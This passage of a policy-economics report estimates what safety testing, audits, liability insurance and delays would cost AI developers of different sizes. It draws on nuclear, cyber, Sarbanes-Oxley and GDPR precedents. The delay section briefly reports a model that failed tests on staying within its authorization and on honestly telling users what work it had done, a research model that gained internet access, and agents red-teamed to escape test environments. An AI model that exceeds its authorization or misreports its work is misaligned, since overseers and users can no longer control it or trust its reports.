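The narrow version would force someone to study catastrophes in advance, but insurers may not want to sell the cover. Trout gathers from conversations with insurers that a few might offer a few hundred million dollars of it, for a premium of about 6% to 10% of the limit. He expects the market to fail much past $500 million. He proposes encouraging developers to form a mutual, an insurer they would own together, and threatening them with a more expensive joint underwriting association if they don't. Regulators can make insurers form this kind of pool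 to cover risks the ordinary market refuses.

Trout prefers the mutual because it returns surpluses to its members and can borrow engineers from them. Most of the well-known cases of insurers improving safety in other industries also involve mutuals. He would bar captive insurers partly to protect competition, since small developers would struggle to find cover if the largest developers insured themselves.

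Trout's design would still burden Developer B far more than Developer A. If the premium were 6% to 10% of a $2 billion limit, it would come to $120 million to $200 million, which is more than B's revenue but 0.3% to 0.6% of A's. Trout says the major developers could afford the premiums. He suggests in a footnote that, if the mandate extended to smaller firms, the required cover could increase with a developer's activity.

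Scaling the insurance requirement to activity works only with a sensible measure of activity. If A needs $2 billion of cover and the requirement shrinks in proportion to revenue, B needs just $5.7 million, which would pay for almost none of the damage from a $20 billion accident. Training compute would be a better measure, though still a rough one.

Even the full $2 billion plus B's own $1 billion would pay for only 15% of the harm. Trout replies that insurers probably don't try much harder once the possible loss is large enough. This is plausible, since an insurer that could lose $2 billion on B already has ample reason to inspect it.

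### The record of cyber insurance

The case for inspection depends on insurers being able to tell a careful developer from a careless one. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, doubt that they can because of what happened in cyber insurance. In 2012, the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to help that market grow, hoping that insurers would find out which security measures worked and offer discounts to customers who adopted them.

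The market grew, but most insurers ended up setting premiums by a customer's revenue and industry. They relied mainly on long questionnaires rather than in-depth tests of a customer's systems, and a company could truthfully answer that it encrypted its data even if it did so badly. Insurers also had a reason not to record incidents in detail, because plaintiffs might obtain the reports and use them in court. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to do no better, since AI systems are harder to assess and data goes out of date quickly, which would put *q* close to zero.

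Trout accepts that pricing a particular developer's risk will be very hard, but replies that insurers can make safeguards a condition of cover, as cyber insurers have done with multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login). Even a crude premium based on size makes a developer pay more as it deploys its models more widely. Trout would count this extra charge as a benefit because he thinks competition pushes developers to deploy too fast.

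Trout also defends insurers' record on rare disasters. A 1981 study inferred from nuclear premiums that insurers expected serious core damage about once in 400 years of reactor operation. A government-commissioned report had estimated once in 20,000 years, and a later review of events found the insurers' figure more accurate. Insurers did much worse with terrorism, which they typically included in commercial policies for free before the attacks of September 11, 2001, cost them $32.5 billion. Trout concludes that insurers cope fairly well with dangers they have recognized but very badly with ones they haven't.

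The two sides also disagree about the surge in cyber claims around 2020. Schwarcz and Wolff take it as evidence of how little insurers understood ransomware, while Trout blames the pandemic and notes that claims later fell back relative to premiums. But an insurer can stay profitable without making anyone safer. Trout's figures cover whole lines of insurance, and he concedes that they are little help in judging how well insurers price each customer's risk. Insurance would give B a reason to take the precaution only if B's premium reflected its own risk.

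The cyber evidence is weaker evidence against a narrow mandate, because an insurer with seven large customers can test each one's systems, unlike an insurer with thousands of small ones. The $2.4 million audit priced earlier would equal 2% of a $120 million premium but 300 times the price of an $8,000 policy. The pool that insures American nuclear plants employs nuclear engineers, inspects each site and adds a surcharge if it finds problems. But a reactor changes little from one year to the next, and engineers understand reactor failures far better than anyone understands AI models.

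Both sides agree that insurers lack data on incidents and, left to themselves, will exclude or cap catastrophic losses. Schwarcz and Wolff want regulators to require reports of AI harms, along with early audits and tests. CSIS describes a July 2026 industry report, by people from Trout's company and several large insurers and brokers, that calls for a voluntary, anonymous incident database at a federal agency. A legislator unsure whether to mandate insurance could start with incident reporting, which would cost developers much less than a premium.

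### How nuclear operators share the cost

Trout's narrow mandate has a precedent in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which Congress passed after utilities had largely refused to build reactors without affordable insurance. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) explains how compensation would be funded after an accident at a large reactor.

1. The operator's own insurance pays first. Every site must have $500 million of liability cover, the most that insurers will sell. The only seller is American Nuclear Insurers, the pool with the engineers.
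2. If that runs out, the owners of all large reactors share the remaining damages equally, up to about $158 million per reactor. They pay this "retrospective premium" only after an accident. With 95 reactors, the layer is worth about $15 billion.
3. A surcharge of up to 5% on those payments can bring the total to about $16.3 billion.
4. The industry owes nothing more. Congress decides whether to compensate victims further, and the Act doesn't specify where the money would come from.

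Owners pay at most $24.7 million per reactor per year, so a full $158 million share would take more than six years to collect. Spreading out the payments protects the owners but may delay compensation to victims. In return for the cap, the owners accept all liability to the public and, after a severe release of radiation, give up most of their legal defenses.

The first layer of nuclear insurance is cheap. In 2025 a site with one reactor paid about $1.1 million on average, or 0.22% of the limit, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. At the same rate, $2 billion of AI cover would cost B $4.4 million, or 4.4% of its revenue, but there is little reason to expect that rate soon. Nuclear insurers have nearly 70 years of experience, and claims from an American nuclear accident have never exceeded the first layer. The Three Mile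 Island accident in 1979 cost insurers about $71 million.

Critics call the cap a subsidy because it spares the nuclear industry the full cost of the worst accidents. The 2011 disaster at three reactors in Fukushima, Japan, did more than $90 billion of damage to the public. The cap would limit liability for a similar accident at an American site to $47.8 billion. A cap for AI would also make insurance cheaper by leaving victims or taxpayers to bear more of the harm.

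### Whether a new firm could join the pool

An AI version would need a rule for dividing the shared payments. The industry report that CSIS describes, whose authors include researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI, suggests about $500 million of private cover followed by an industry pool in the low tens of billions. Suppose the pool consists of Developer B and six incumbents the size of Developer A, and owes $20 billion after an accident.

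| Rule for sharing $20 billion | Each incumbent pays | Developer B pays | B's payment as a share of its revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally | $2.86 billion | $2.86 billion | 2,860% |
| In proportion to revenue | $3.33 billion | $9.5 million | 9.5% |

An equal share would be nearly three times B's assets, so B would go bankrupt even if the payments were spread over several years, as they are under the nuclear rules. If each member had a 0.1% chance of causing the accident in any year, B would have a 0.6% chance of going bankrupt because of an accident another member caused, six times its chance of causing the accident itself.

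If members shared accident costs in proportion to revenue, B would pay only about $67,000 a year on average, although its model imposes $20 million of expected harm. The six incumbents would cover the rest, and could easily afford to, at about $3.3 million each, or 0.01% of revenue. But because other members would pay more than 99.9% of the shared cost of any accident B caused, they would want the right to inspect B and insist on changes. Lowering a new firm's share would strengthen the incumbents' case for supervising it.

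This would give them considerable power over a competitor. They could insist on a standard they already meet, learn what B is building, or delay its application. If B couldn't operate without joining, a three-month wait would cost it $138 million at the rate of loss assumed earlier. Trout's idea of lending developers' engineers to the mutual would bring in expertise, but could give A's staff access to B's training runs.

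A mutual with no competitors might also resist higher safety standards. Negligence depends heavily on industry practice, so a member that adopts a better safeguard can make the others look careless. Trout warns that a monopoly insurer could oppose such improvements to keep claims down, and recommends strict liability, which would remove the advantage of doing so. Without strict liability, a new firm that competed on safety might face opposition from its own insurer.

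The nuclear industry's experience doesn't settle whether AI developers that owned a mutual insurer would use it to exclude competitors. Every nuclear operator must have property insurance for cleaning up its own site, and a single company provides it: Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual owned by the operators it insures. But utilities in different regions rarely compete for the same customers, so they have much less to gain from excluding one another than AI developers would.

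The incumbents' one legitimate worry would be that a poor member couldn't pay after an accident, leaving less for victims. The standard nuclear policy in the Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR, *§ 140.109 Appendix I*) limits the second layer to the premiums that insurers actually receive after an accident, plus any contingent liability of their own. The AI pool could reasonably ask B to set aside $9.5 million in advance, but B couldn't set aside $2.86 billion.

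A law could require the mutual to admit any developer that meets published conditions. Outside engineers would do the inspections, and a regulator would hear appeals by a fixed deadline. The joint underwriting association has a simpler advantage, since the insurers who own it don't sell AI models and gain nothing by keeping B out. Trout ranks it second because he expects it to lead to higher premiums and less effort to prevent losses, but a competition official might well rank it first.

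Under Price-Anderson, operators of reactors below 100 megawatts need at most $74 million of private cover and owe nothing for accidents elsewhere. The government pays for damage above the private cover, up to a total of $560 million. These easier terms are reasonable because a small reactor generally contains less radioactive material, but B's low revenue doesn't show that its model could do less harm.

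### Catastrophe bonds and government money

A new mutual would also start with little money. If seven members each paid $20 million a year, they would need about 14 years to collect $2 billion, enough for one full claim. Until then, the mutual would depend on members' promises or outside capital.

A catastrophe bond raises money from outside investors, who put it into a secure account and earn interest, plus extra for the risk they take. If a specified disaster happens, some or all of the money goes towards the losses. Otherwise, the investors get it back when the bond ends, often after about three years. Google's parent company, Alphabet, has used these bonds to cover earthquake risk.

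Suppose B raised $500 million this way and investors wanted an extra 5% a year. B would pay $25 million a year, a quarter of its revenue, plus legal and modelling fees, which are proportionally higher for small bonds. B's ability to cover a loss would not be in doubt, because the cash would already be set aside. But B and its investors might argue for years over whether a model caused a loss, while scientists can measure an earthquake within hours. An AI disaster would probably also bring down technology shares, whereas investors like earthquake bonds partly because earthquakes have little to do with the stock market.

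Alternatively, the government could promise to pay for losses above a certain size. Congress did this for terrorism in 2002, after insurers had withdrawn cover. CSIS recommends preparing a similar promise for AI, modelled on the Price-Anderson Act. Federal money would be available only after private insurance and an industry pool had paid.

If the government covered all damages above $500 million for free, it would take on $19.5 million of expected harm a year from each developer. Developer A would save that amount because it would otherwise have paid the damages itself, while B would save far less because it could never have paid most of them. The free cover would also reduce A's savings from the $5 million precaution from $10 million a year to $250,000, so A would no longer have a financial reason to take it.

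| Way to pay for losses above $500 million | Cost to Developer B | Effect on care | Who bears the largest losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry pool, shared by revenue | $67,000 a year on average | Poor unless other members inspect B | Victims, once the pool runs out |
| Catastrophe bond for $500 million | $25 million a year, plus fees | Depends on how the price follows risk | Victims, once investors' money runs out |
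| Free government cover | None | Poor, especially for firms that could have paid | Taxpayers |
| Government cover at the expected cost | $19.5 million a year | Good if the price follows risk | Taxpayers |

B would still have to insure the first $500 million, which would cost $1.1 million at the nuclear rate but $30 million to $50 million at the rates Trout heard from insurers. The compulsory first layer could therefore be a bigger obstacle for B than all the losses above it. Legislators who want to help new firms might do better to subsidize that layer or phase it in.

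A government backstop would give developers less reason to be careful from the first day, an effect CSIS overlooks when it says the backstop would cost nothing if no catastrophe ever triggered it. The industry report that CSIS describes raises a similar concern about the terrorism insurance program, which it says works as a subsidy. Charging developers for the backstop would help, provided the charge depended on each developer's safety. Trout thinks the worst arrangement is a national compensation fund financed by a flat tax, because it pays victims without rewarding anyone for preventing accidents.

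Congress would also need to define in advance which events the insurance covers. After the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, the drug company Merck and its insurers fought over about $1.4 billion because the insurers argued that an exclusion for acts of war applied. They settled in January 2024. A new AI firm probably would not survive waiting that long for a payout.

No arrangement can cover every possible loss. Weil cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, and an insurer could no more pay damages on that scale than a start-up could. He would therefore require insurers to publish their risk assessments, make them liable for false ones, and have public officials monitor the risks that premiums don't reflect.

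### Proposals in 2026

Compulsory insurance for frontier developers appears to have academic supporters but no bill of its own in Congress. Weil says an amendment could add it to the FRONTIER Act. Eastland's *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (2026) reports that the Trump administration prefers existing liability law to new AI rules, though there are few precedents on whether the developer or the user should pay. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) describes September talks about letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers are taking reasonable precautions.

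Other proposals would change developers' legal obligations. In October, Rep. Lori Trahan released a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). On the same day, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a framework for catastrophic AI risks (Grande, 2026, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). By contrast, an Illinois bill, SB 3444, would limit lawsuits over disasters such as 100 deaths or $1 billion of property damage if the developer hadn't acted intentionally or recklessly and had published safety reports. In April, Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) reported that OpenAI supported the bill.

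Liability insurance pays only what the policyholder owes, so a liability shield like the one in SB 3444 would greatly reduce what insurance required for catastrophes would cover. Making lawsuits easier to win would increase that coverage, but without a mandate the change would mostly affect rich developers. If a new law raised victims' chance of winning in court after the $20 billion accident from 50% to 100%, A's expected payment would rise by $10 million a year and B's by only $500,000.

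## Adding up the cost for three developers

The totals below combine the earlier estimates for testing, the safety case and the audit with the cost of insurance that a developer might choose to buy or a customer might require. Most of the unit prices are assumptions.

In the middle case, Developer B tests one model, writes a safety case and updates it twice, has the model audited, and buys $50 million of liability insurance for a premium of 3% of the limit. Developer A does the same for five models under one policy. Developer C retests and repairs its model's refusals, compares its product with the original safety case, pays for a short outside check, and buys $5 million of insurance.

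The low case for A and B assumes that the cost of running the models falls to a fifth and that the auditor reads only documents. A insures itself and updates one safety case instead of writing five, while B buys $10 million of cover. C relies on the original safety case, runs few new tests, skips the audit and buys $1 million of cover.

In the high case, A's and B's models cost 18 times as much to run and are dangerous enough to need longer safety cases. The auditor examines company practices, and insurance premiums reach 10% of the policy limit. A buys $300 million of cover, the amount OpenAI reportedly secured. C has trained its model on specialist material in biology or computer security, so it needs a full safety case, an audit of the model and the same tests as B in the middle case.

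| Yearly cost (low / middle / high) | Developer A, $ millions | Developer B, $ millions | Developer C, $ thousands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing and red teaming | 7.6 / 9.0 / 39.6 | 1.5 / 1.8 / 7.9 | 3 / 213 / 1,800 |
| Safety case | 1.0 / 3.6 / 5.1 | 0.5 / 0.7 / 1.0 | 25 / 25 / 450 |
| Third-party audit | 0.2 / 3.5 / 12.0 | 0.2 / 0.7 / 2.4 | 0 / 50 / 700 |
| Insurance premium | 0 / 1.5 / 30.0 | 0.3 / 1.5 / 5.0 | 55 / 175 / 525 |
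| **Total** | **8.8 / 17.6 / 86.7** | **2.5 / 4.7 / 16.3** | **83 / 463 / 3,475** |
| Share of revenue | 0.03% / 0.05% / 0.25% | 2.5% / 4.7% / 16.3% | 1.7% / 9.3% / 70% |

At the middle values, the costs take up a share of B's revenue more than 90 times as large as the share they take of A's. C has the widest range of costs, but it largely controls where in that range it falls, because the high case arises only if C trains its model to do something dangerous. A firm facing a bill of 70% of revenue would presumably sell a different product. The high totals also assume that every item is expensive in the same year, which is unlikely for any of the three.

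B's middle total could more than double if it included the $4 million cost of monitoring its reinforcement learning runs and the $1.5 million cost of keeping someone on call at all hours. Reasonable people could disagree about whether to include them, because both are partly ordinary security spending.

The table also omits damages that developers pay themselves. If A faced one $1 million claim per $100 million of revenue, as assumed earlier, it would pay about $350 million a year, 20 times its middle total. But damages are a cost of causing harm, and A would probably owe more if it tested less.

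### What it costs to develop a model

The training run behind a leading model now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) puts the operating cost of training GPT-6 Astra at $500 million to $1 billion, based on 100,000 chips running for 90 to 120 days at $2.50 to $3.50 per chip per hour. Infobae doesn't attribute the estimate to anyone, but it roughly matches Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which uses Epoch AI's data to show that the cost of the most expensive run has risen about tenfold since GPT-4 in 2023, to hundreds of millions of dollars.

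Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, expects the next model to need 400,000 chips. If OpenAI ran them for as long and paid the same prices, the run would cost about $2 billion to $4 billion.

The final training run is a small part of the cost, because developers also pay for experiments, artificial training data and models they never release. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's research computing budget of roughly $5 billion in 2024. The shares at two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, were 22.6% and 12.3%. These estimates have wide margins of error, and MiniMax's share falls to about 12% without its Hailuo models.

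B's assumed training run cost $140 million. At MiniMax's ratio, the computing to develop the model would cost about $620 million. At OpenAI's ratio, it would cost nearly $1.5 billion, more than B owns. A newcomer may be closer to the lower figure, since it can learn from the leaders which ideas work. Denain and Wu find that MiniMax fits this explanation but Z.ai doesn't.

Anthropic is the best guide for A. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at least $5.9 billion of Anthropic's computing bill for the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use. Doubling that gives about $11.9 billion a year, or $2.4 billion for each of A's five models. The annual figure is probably too low for 2026, because Anthropic's total computing bill rose to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter alone, according to Epoch AI's *The finances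 of AI*.

C's own cost is an assumption: $1 million to adapt an open model.

| Assurance total as a share of | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's yearly development cost ($11.9 billion) | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.7% |
| B's final training run ($140 million) | 1.8% | 3.4% | 12% |
| B's development cost ($620 million) | 0.4% | 0.8% | 2.6% |
| C's adaptation cost ($1 million) | 8% | 46% | 350% |

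Comparing B's bill with its final training run alone makes the burden look more than four times as heavy as it is. An investor who has put up $620 million for a model is unlikely to withdraw over another $5 million. For C, however, checking the product can cost more than making it.

### What a delay costs

Waiting for a test or an audit costs a developer roughly

*m* × (*w* + *x* × *y*)

where *m* is the length of the delay in months, *w* the monthly spending that the wait turns to waste, *y* the monthly revenue the new model would have brought in, and *x* the fraction of that revenue that the developer never recovers.

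OpenAI's experience in 2026 gives some idea of the costs. In August it stopped training the newest models it planned to release for two weeks and kept its largest planned runs on hold, according to Channel 24's *OpenAI приостановила разработку новых нейросетей из-за риска потери контроля*. A second pause began in September, after a research model got limited internet access through a configuration error. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI used part of this pause to have teams of AI agents try to break out of its test environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before it resumed training on October 1.

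OpenAI also called off the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed safety and alignment tests, including on honesty (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*). It released a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, on November 17.

Reuters' *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026), citing The Information, implies that OpenAI was spending an average of $123 million a day, or about $1.4 billion over the 11-day pause. That is about 16 times A's high total for a whole year. The pause cost OpenAI far less than that, because it went on serving customers and its staff were repairing security flaws. But if a tenth of the spending was wasted, the pause cost about $136 million, more than A's high total.

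OpenAI's sales still rose by roughly 50% in the third quarter, to $10 billion, Jin reports in *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*. The August pause and nearly all of the September one fell in that quarter, so customers kept paying while training was paused. If a training pause reduces sales, it does so later, when the next model arrives late.

It would therefore be a mistake to say that a month's postponement of GPT-6.1 Astra cost OpenAI a month's revenue, or $3.3 billion. Customers could still use the older model. What was at stake was growth, which at the third quarter's pace added about $480 million to revenue each month. (The pace over a longer period was slower. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI’s most important number*, found that OpenAI's annualized revenue tripled in a year, which is about 10% a month instead of 14%.)

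A developer that loses sales also avoids the cost of serving them. OpenAI's gross margin was 39% in the first quarter, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tripled revenue to $5.7 billion in Q1*, so $480 million of sales would yield about $190 million in gross profit. If a quarter of the growth depended on the new model, a month's delay cost OpenAI about $47 million. That is about one-seventieth of the naive figure but nearly three times A's middle total.

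Annualized revenue is a risky starting point for this kind of estimate, and reported quarterly revenue is safer. In October, OpenAI put its annualized revenue at about $50 billion, some $20 billion less than the figure it had given investors a month earlier, according to Dir.bg's *OpenAI губи над 10 млрд. долара за тримесечие въпреки рекордните приходи*. Monthly revenue would be about $4.2 billion using the October figure and $5.8 billion using the earlier one.

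Some lost customers may never come back. Before GPT-6.2 Astra appeared, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 overtook GPT-6 Astra on some coding tests, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon beat GPT-6 Astra on a general index at a lower launch price, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026). Falling behind seems to hurt sales. The newsletter thezvi attributes Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter to a period of weaker model quality, although seasonal demand may have played a part.

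Only part of this is a cost of safety. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI thought GPT-6.1 Astra wasn't good enough at staying within its authorization or telling users what work it had done. Those faults would have bothered customers too. The time also went into improving the product, since GPT-6.2 Astra costs about a third less per task than GPT-6 Astra on the index that Mynavi News cites.

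The next table shows what a month's delay would cost the three developers, assuming that the new model would have brought in a tenth of the month's revenue and that half of that amount is never recovered.

| One month's delay | Developer A | Developer B | Developer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All revenue for the month (far too high) | $2.9 billion | $8.3 million | $420,000 |
| Revenue lost for good (5%) | $146 million | $420,000 | $21,000 |
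| Cash burned during the month | Little | $46 million | None (assumed) |
| Middle assurance total for a whole year | $17.6 million | $4.7 million | $463,000 |

A firm like Anthropic loses sales when it waits, so cash burn is the wrong measure for A. Anthropic's operating loss in the first half of 2026 was only $693 million on revenue of $16.3 billion, and it made an operating profit in the second quarter, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. B has few sales to lose but uses up nearly 5% of its assets every month. If the whole $46 million counts as a cost of assurance, B's middle total rises from 4.7% of its revenue to 51%. Even if B's staff can do useful work in the meantime and only a tenth of the money is wasted, the month costs about as much as the year's tests, safety case, audit and insurance together.

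B should therefore be willing to pay for speed. Doubling the auditors' day rate adds $1.5 million to the most expensive audit. That is worth paying to shorten the wait by one day if all of B's burn counts as a cost of waiting, or by ten days if only a tenth of it does. For C, the fees matter more than the wait, unless its first big contract depends on the result.

### How many firms the market can hold

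A bill keeps a firm out only if the firm couldn't have earned enough to pay it. The standard way to estimate this is a model by Antoine Augustin Cournot, a 19th-century French mathematician, in which identical firms choose how much to sell and the price falls as their combined sales rise. In the version with linear demand, the price is

*P* = *a* − *bQ*

Here *P* is the price of one unit of AI service and *Q* the number of units all firms sell in a year. *a* is the price at which nobody would buy, and *b* is the amount by which the price falls with each additional unit. Supplying a unit costs *c*. (Some of these letters had other meanings in earlier formulas.)

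When *n* firms compete and each picks its most profitable quantity given what the others sell, each sells (*a* − *c*) / (*b*(*n* + 1)) units and earns (*a* − *c*) / (*n* + 1) on each. Multiplying the two gives its yearly profit before fixed costs:

*S* / (*n* + 1)², where *S* = (*a* − *c*)² / *b*

*S* measures the size of the market in dollars a year. It isn't the industry's revenue but twice what customers would gain in total if firms sold at cost. Let *F* be the fixed cost, meaning everything a firm must spend in a year however little it sells, including the development of its models. Firms keep entering until another one couldn't cover *F*, which happens at

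*n* = √(*S* / *F*) − 1

rounded down to a whole number.

If *S* is $120 billion and *F* is $4 billion, the formula gives 4.5, so the market can support four firms. Each earns $4.8 billion before fixed costs, which leaves $0.8 billion after them. With a fifth firm, each would earn only $3.3 billion, less than its $4 billion fixed cost. Assurance would therefore have to add more than $0.8 billion to every firm's yearly fixed cost to drive one of the four out. A's high total of $87 million is about a ninth of that.

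Firms like C that sell specialized products built on open models might compete in a market a thousand times smaller. With *S* at $120 million and *F* at $4 million, the market again has room for four firms, but the fourth has only $0.8 million to spare, so an extra $1 million a year would remove it. C's middle total of $463,000 would leave all four in business, while its high total of $3.5 million would remove one.

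### What the calculation leaves out

Real firms have different costs, and a small disadvantage can matter more than the whole assurance bill. If the fourth firm in the large market pays more than its rivals to supply each unit, by 2% of *a* − *c*, its profit before fixed costs falls from $4.8 billion to about $4.06 billion, leaving only about $60 million for assurance. That would cover B's high total but not A's. If the disadvantage is 3%, the firm can't enter even if assurance is free. Higher chip costs could create such a disadvantage, so a failed entry doesn't by itself show that safety rules were to blame.

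The model also covers only a single year, while investors may wait many years for a profit. Anthropic spent $7.3 billion on computing in 2025 and had $4.6 billion of revenue. Under the model it should have left the market, but by the following June investors had given it $141 billion in total, according to thezvi. OpenAI expects to burn another $40 billion in 2027 while its revenue triples, Reuters reports. Fees matter less to a firm whose investors will wait this long, but if they stop waiting, one badly timed delay could do more damage than several years of fees.

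Finally, the model treats assurance only as an expense, although it may also help a developer sell. Anthropic's Dario Amodei argues that businesses want models they can easily control and understand, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). He sells such models, so this is hardly independent evidence, but even a small effect could cover the cost of assurance. If assurance raised *a* − *c* by 1% for every firm, *S* would grow by about 2% and each of the four firms in the large market would earn another $96 million a year, which is more than A's high total.

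### Which assumptions change the answer

The $0.8 billion to spare depends partly on where the rounding falls, so it is worth trying other values.

| Market size *S* | Fixed cost *F* | Firms that fit | Added cost that removes one |
|---|---|---|---|
| $120 billion | $4 billion | 4 | $0.8 billion |
| $240 billion | $4 billion | 6 | $0.9 billion |
| $120 billion | $4.7 billion | 4 | $0.1 billion |
| $120 billion | $12 billion | 2 | $1.3 billion |
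| $120 million | $4 million | 4 | $0.8 million |
| $120 million | $3 million | 5 | $0.3 million |

The row with a fixed cost of $12 billion is closest to what Anthropic seems to spend. It leaves room for only two firms, and the cost of computing keeps the others out. A's high total doesn't remove a firm from any of the large markets, although it comes close when *F* is $4.7 billion. In the last row, C's middle total removes the fifth firm. Whether assurance costs deter firms like C therefore depends on small differences in *F* that outsiders probably don't know.

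Errors in the assumed unit prices matter less at the frontier. If every price were ten times too low, A's middle total would be $176 million, still well under $0.8 billion. The model counts costs that rise with sales, such as reviewing suspicious conversations, in *c* instead of *F*. In the first row, the fourth firm would leave once these costs reduced *a* − *c* by about 9%.

Delay can change the answer even at the frontier. A firm with a fixed cost of $4 billion spends about $333 million a month. If waiting wasted all of that spending, 2.4 months of delay a year would use up the $0.8 billion, but if it wasted only a tenth, even a full year's delay wouldn't. The result depends on how much useful work a developer can do while it waits, and on whether it has to wait at all. Letting B release its model while the auditor finishes could save it more than a subsidy for the entire fee, but customers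 would get the model before anyone independent had checked it.

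## Checking the evidence on compliance costs and entry

The estimates so far suggest that assurance costs would seldom keep out a firm that can afford to train a frontier model, but could deter a small firm like Developer C. These estimates depend heavily on assumed prices, so it is useful to compare them with evidence from other industries, where costly rules have existed long enough for economists to measure who paid and who stayed out of the market.

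### Audits under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Section 404(b) requires a public company's auditor to give a yearly opinion on the company's assessment of its own financial controls. This audit resembles the Illinois audit of AI developers, since both examine a company's procedures and exempt smaller firms.

*Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programs for Congress, measured how audit fees change when a company loses the exemption. GAO identified 539 companies that lost it between 2020 and 2022, drew 102 at random and found audit fees for 98. The median fee rose by $219,000, or 13%, in the year of the change. It also rose by $80,000 the year before, partly because some companies paid their auditors to prepare, and by $47,000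 the year after. GAO warns that the sample doesn't represent all public companies. It also had to use the total audit fee, because auditors don't bill separately for the work required when the exemption ends.

The $219,000 is close to the $200,000 estimated earlier for an AI audit that covers only documents, and equals about 0.2% of Developer B's revenue. But these companies' auditors already knew their accounts, whereas an AI auditor would be new to the developer. Costs can also be much higher than the median. One exempt biotechnology company told GAO that losing its exemption would double its audit fees to $1 million and add $400,000 in internal costs.

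Large companies pay more in dollars but less relative to their size. Fox News' *Sarbanes-Oxley Takes Toll on Smaller Firms* describes an earlier GAO report in which companies worth $75 million or less paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees per $100 of revenue, about nine times the 13 cents paid by companies worth over $1 billion. The gap between B and A in the middle estimates is more than ninetyfold, but A's revenue is also 350 times B's.

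It is harder to tell whether the audit kept companies off the stock market. In 2012 Congress exempted most newly listed companies from it for up to five years. GAO cites a study which found that companies with the new status were about 33% more likely than others to complete a stock-market listing after publicly filing for one. But the same law also relaxed several other rules, so nobody can say how much the audit exemption contributed, and GAO considers the effect on the number of listings unclear. Another study found that some small private companies sold themselves to public ones instead of listing. In AI, B could likewise respond to high costs by selling itself to A. B's researchers would still have jobs, but customers would have one fewer independent supplier.

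The audit exemption had drawbacks. From 2014 to 2016, newly listed exempt companies corrected material errors in their accounts at a rate of 4.0% a year, compared with 2.7% and 1.5% for the two groups of companies that needed the audit. The exempt companies were younger, which may explain part of the difference. Studies that GAO reviewed also found signs that investors demanded a higher return from exempt companies because they knew less about those companies. If AI investors react similarly, a lower share price will offset part of what B saves on the audit fee.

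### Apps, investors and vendors after the GDPR

The most dramatic evidence that compliance can reduce entry comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which took effect in May 2018. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. More than a third of the available apps disappeared when the law took effect, and the entry of new apps fell by 47.2%. The number of new apps that went on to reach 10,000 or 100,000 installations fell nearly as much, so the law also reduced the entry of apps that people wanted.

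The study's main weakness is that it has almost no unaffected apps for comparison, since the GDPR covers any developer that handles EU residents' data. Anything else that changed in the Play Store at about the same time could look like an effect of the law. The researchers also surveyed 650 German app developers, which gives some independent support. One in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch a finished app. The survey covered only developers who had stayed in business, so it may understate the effect.

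A simple calculation shows why the result might apply to C but not to B. A developer enters if it expects more revenue than the project costs. Suppose, as an assumption, that doubling the revenue a project needs halves the number of projects worth starting. If the required revenue rises from *h*₀ to *h*₁, the fraction of entrants that remains is

*h*₀ / *h*₁

A 47.2% fall in entry then means the required revenue rose by 89%. That is believable for an app that costs little to write, especially since the GDPR also made advertising less profitable. C's middle assurance total of $463,000, on top of $1 million to adapt a model, would reduce entry by 32%. B's $4.7 million, on top of $620 million in development costs, would reduce entry by less than 1%.

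Its investors' reaction might be a greater risk to B. Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, compared venture capital deals in the EU with those in the US from 2014 to 2019. After the GDPR took effect, the monthly number of EU deals led by American investors fell by 20.63% relative to US deals, and the amounts invested fell by 13.15%. The estimated falls for EU investors were smaller and not statistically significant. New firms and firms that depended on data lost the most. American investors also joined more deals led by Europeans, presumably because a local partner understood the law better.

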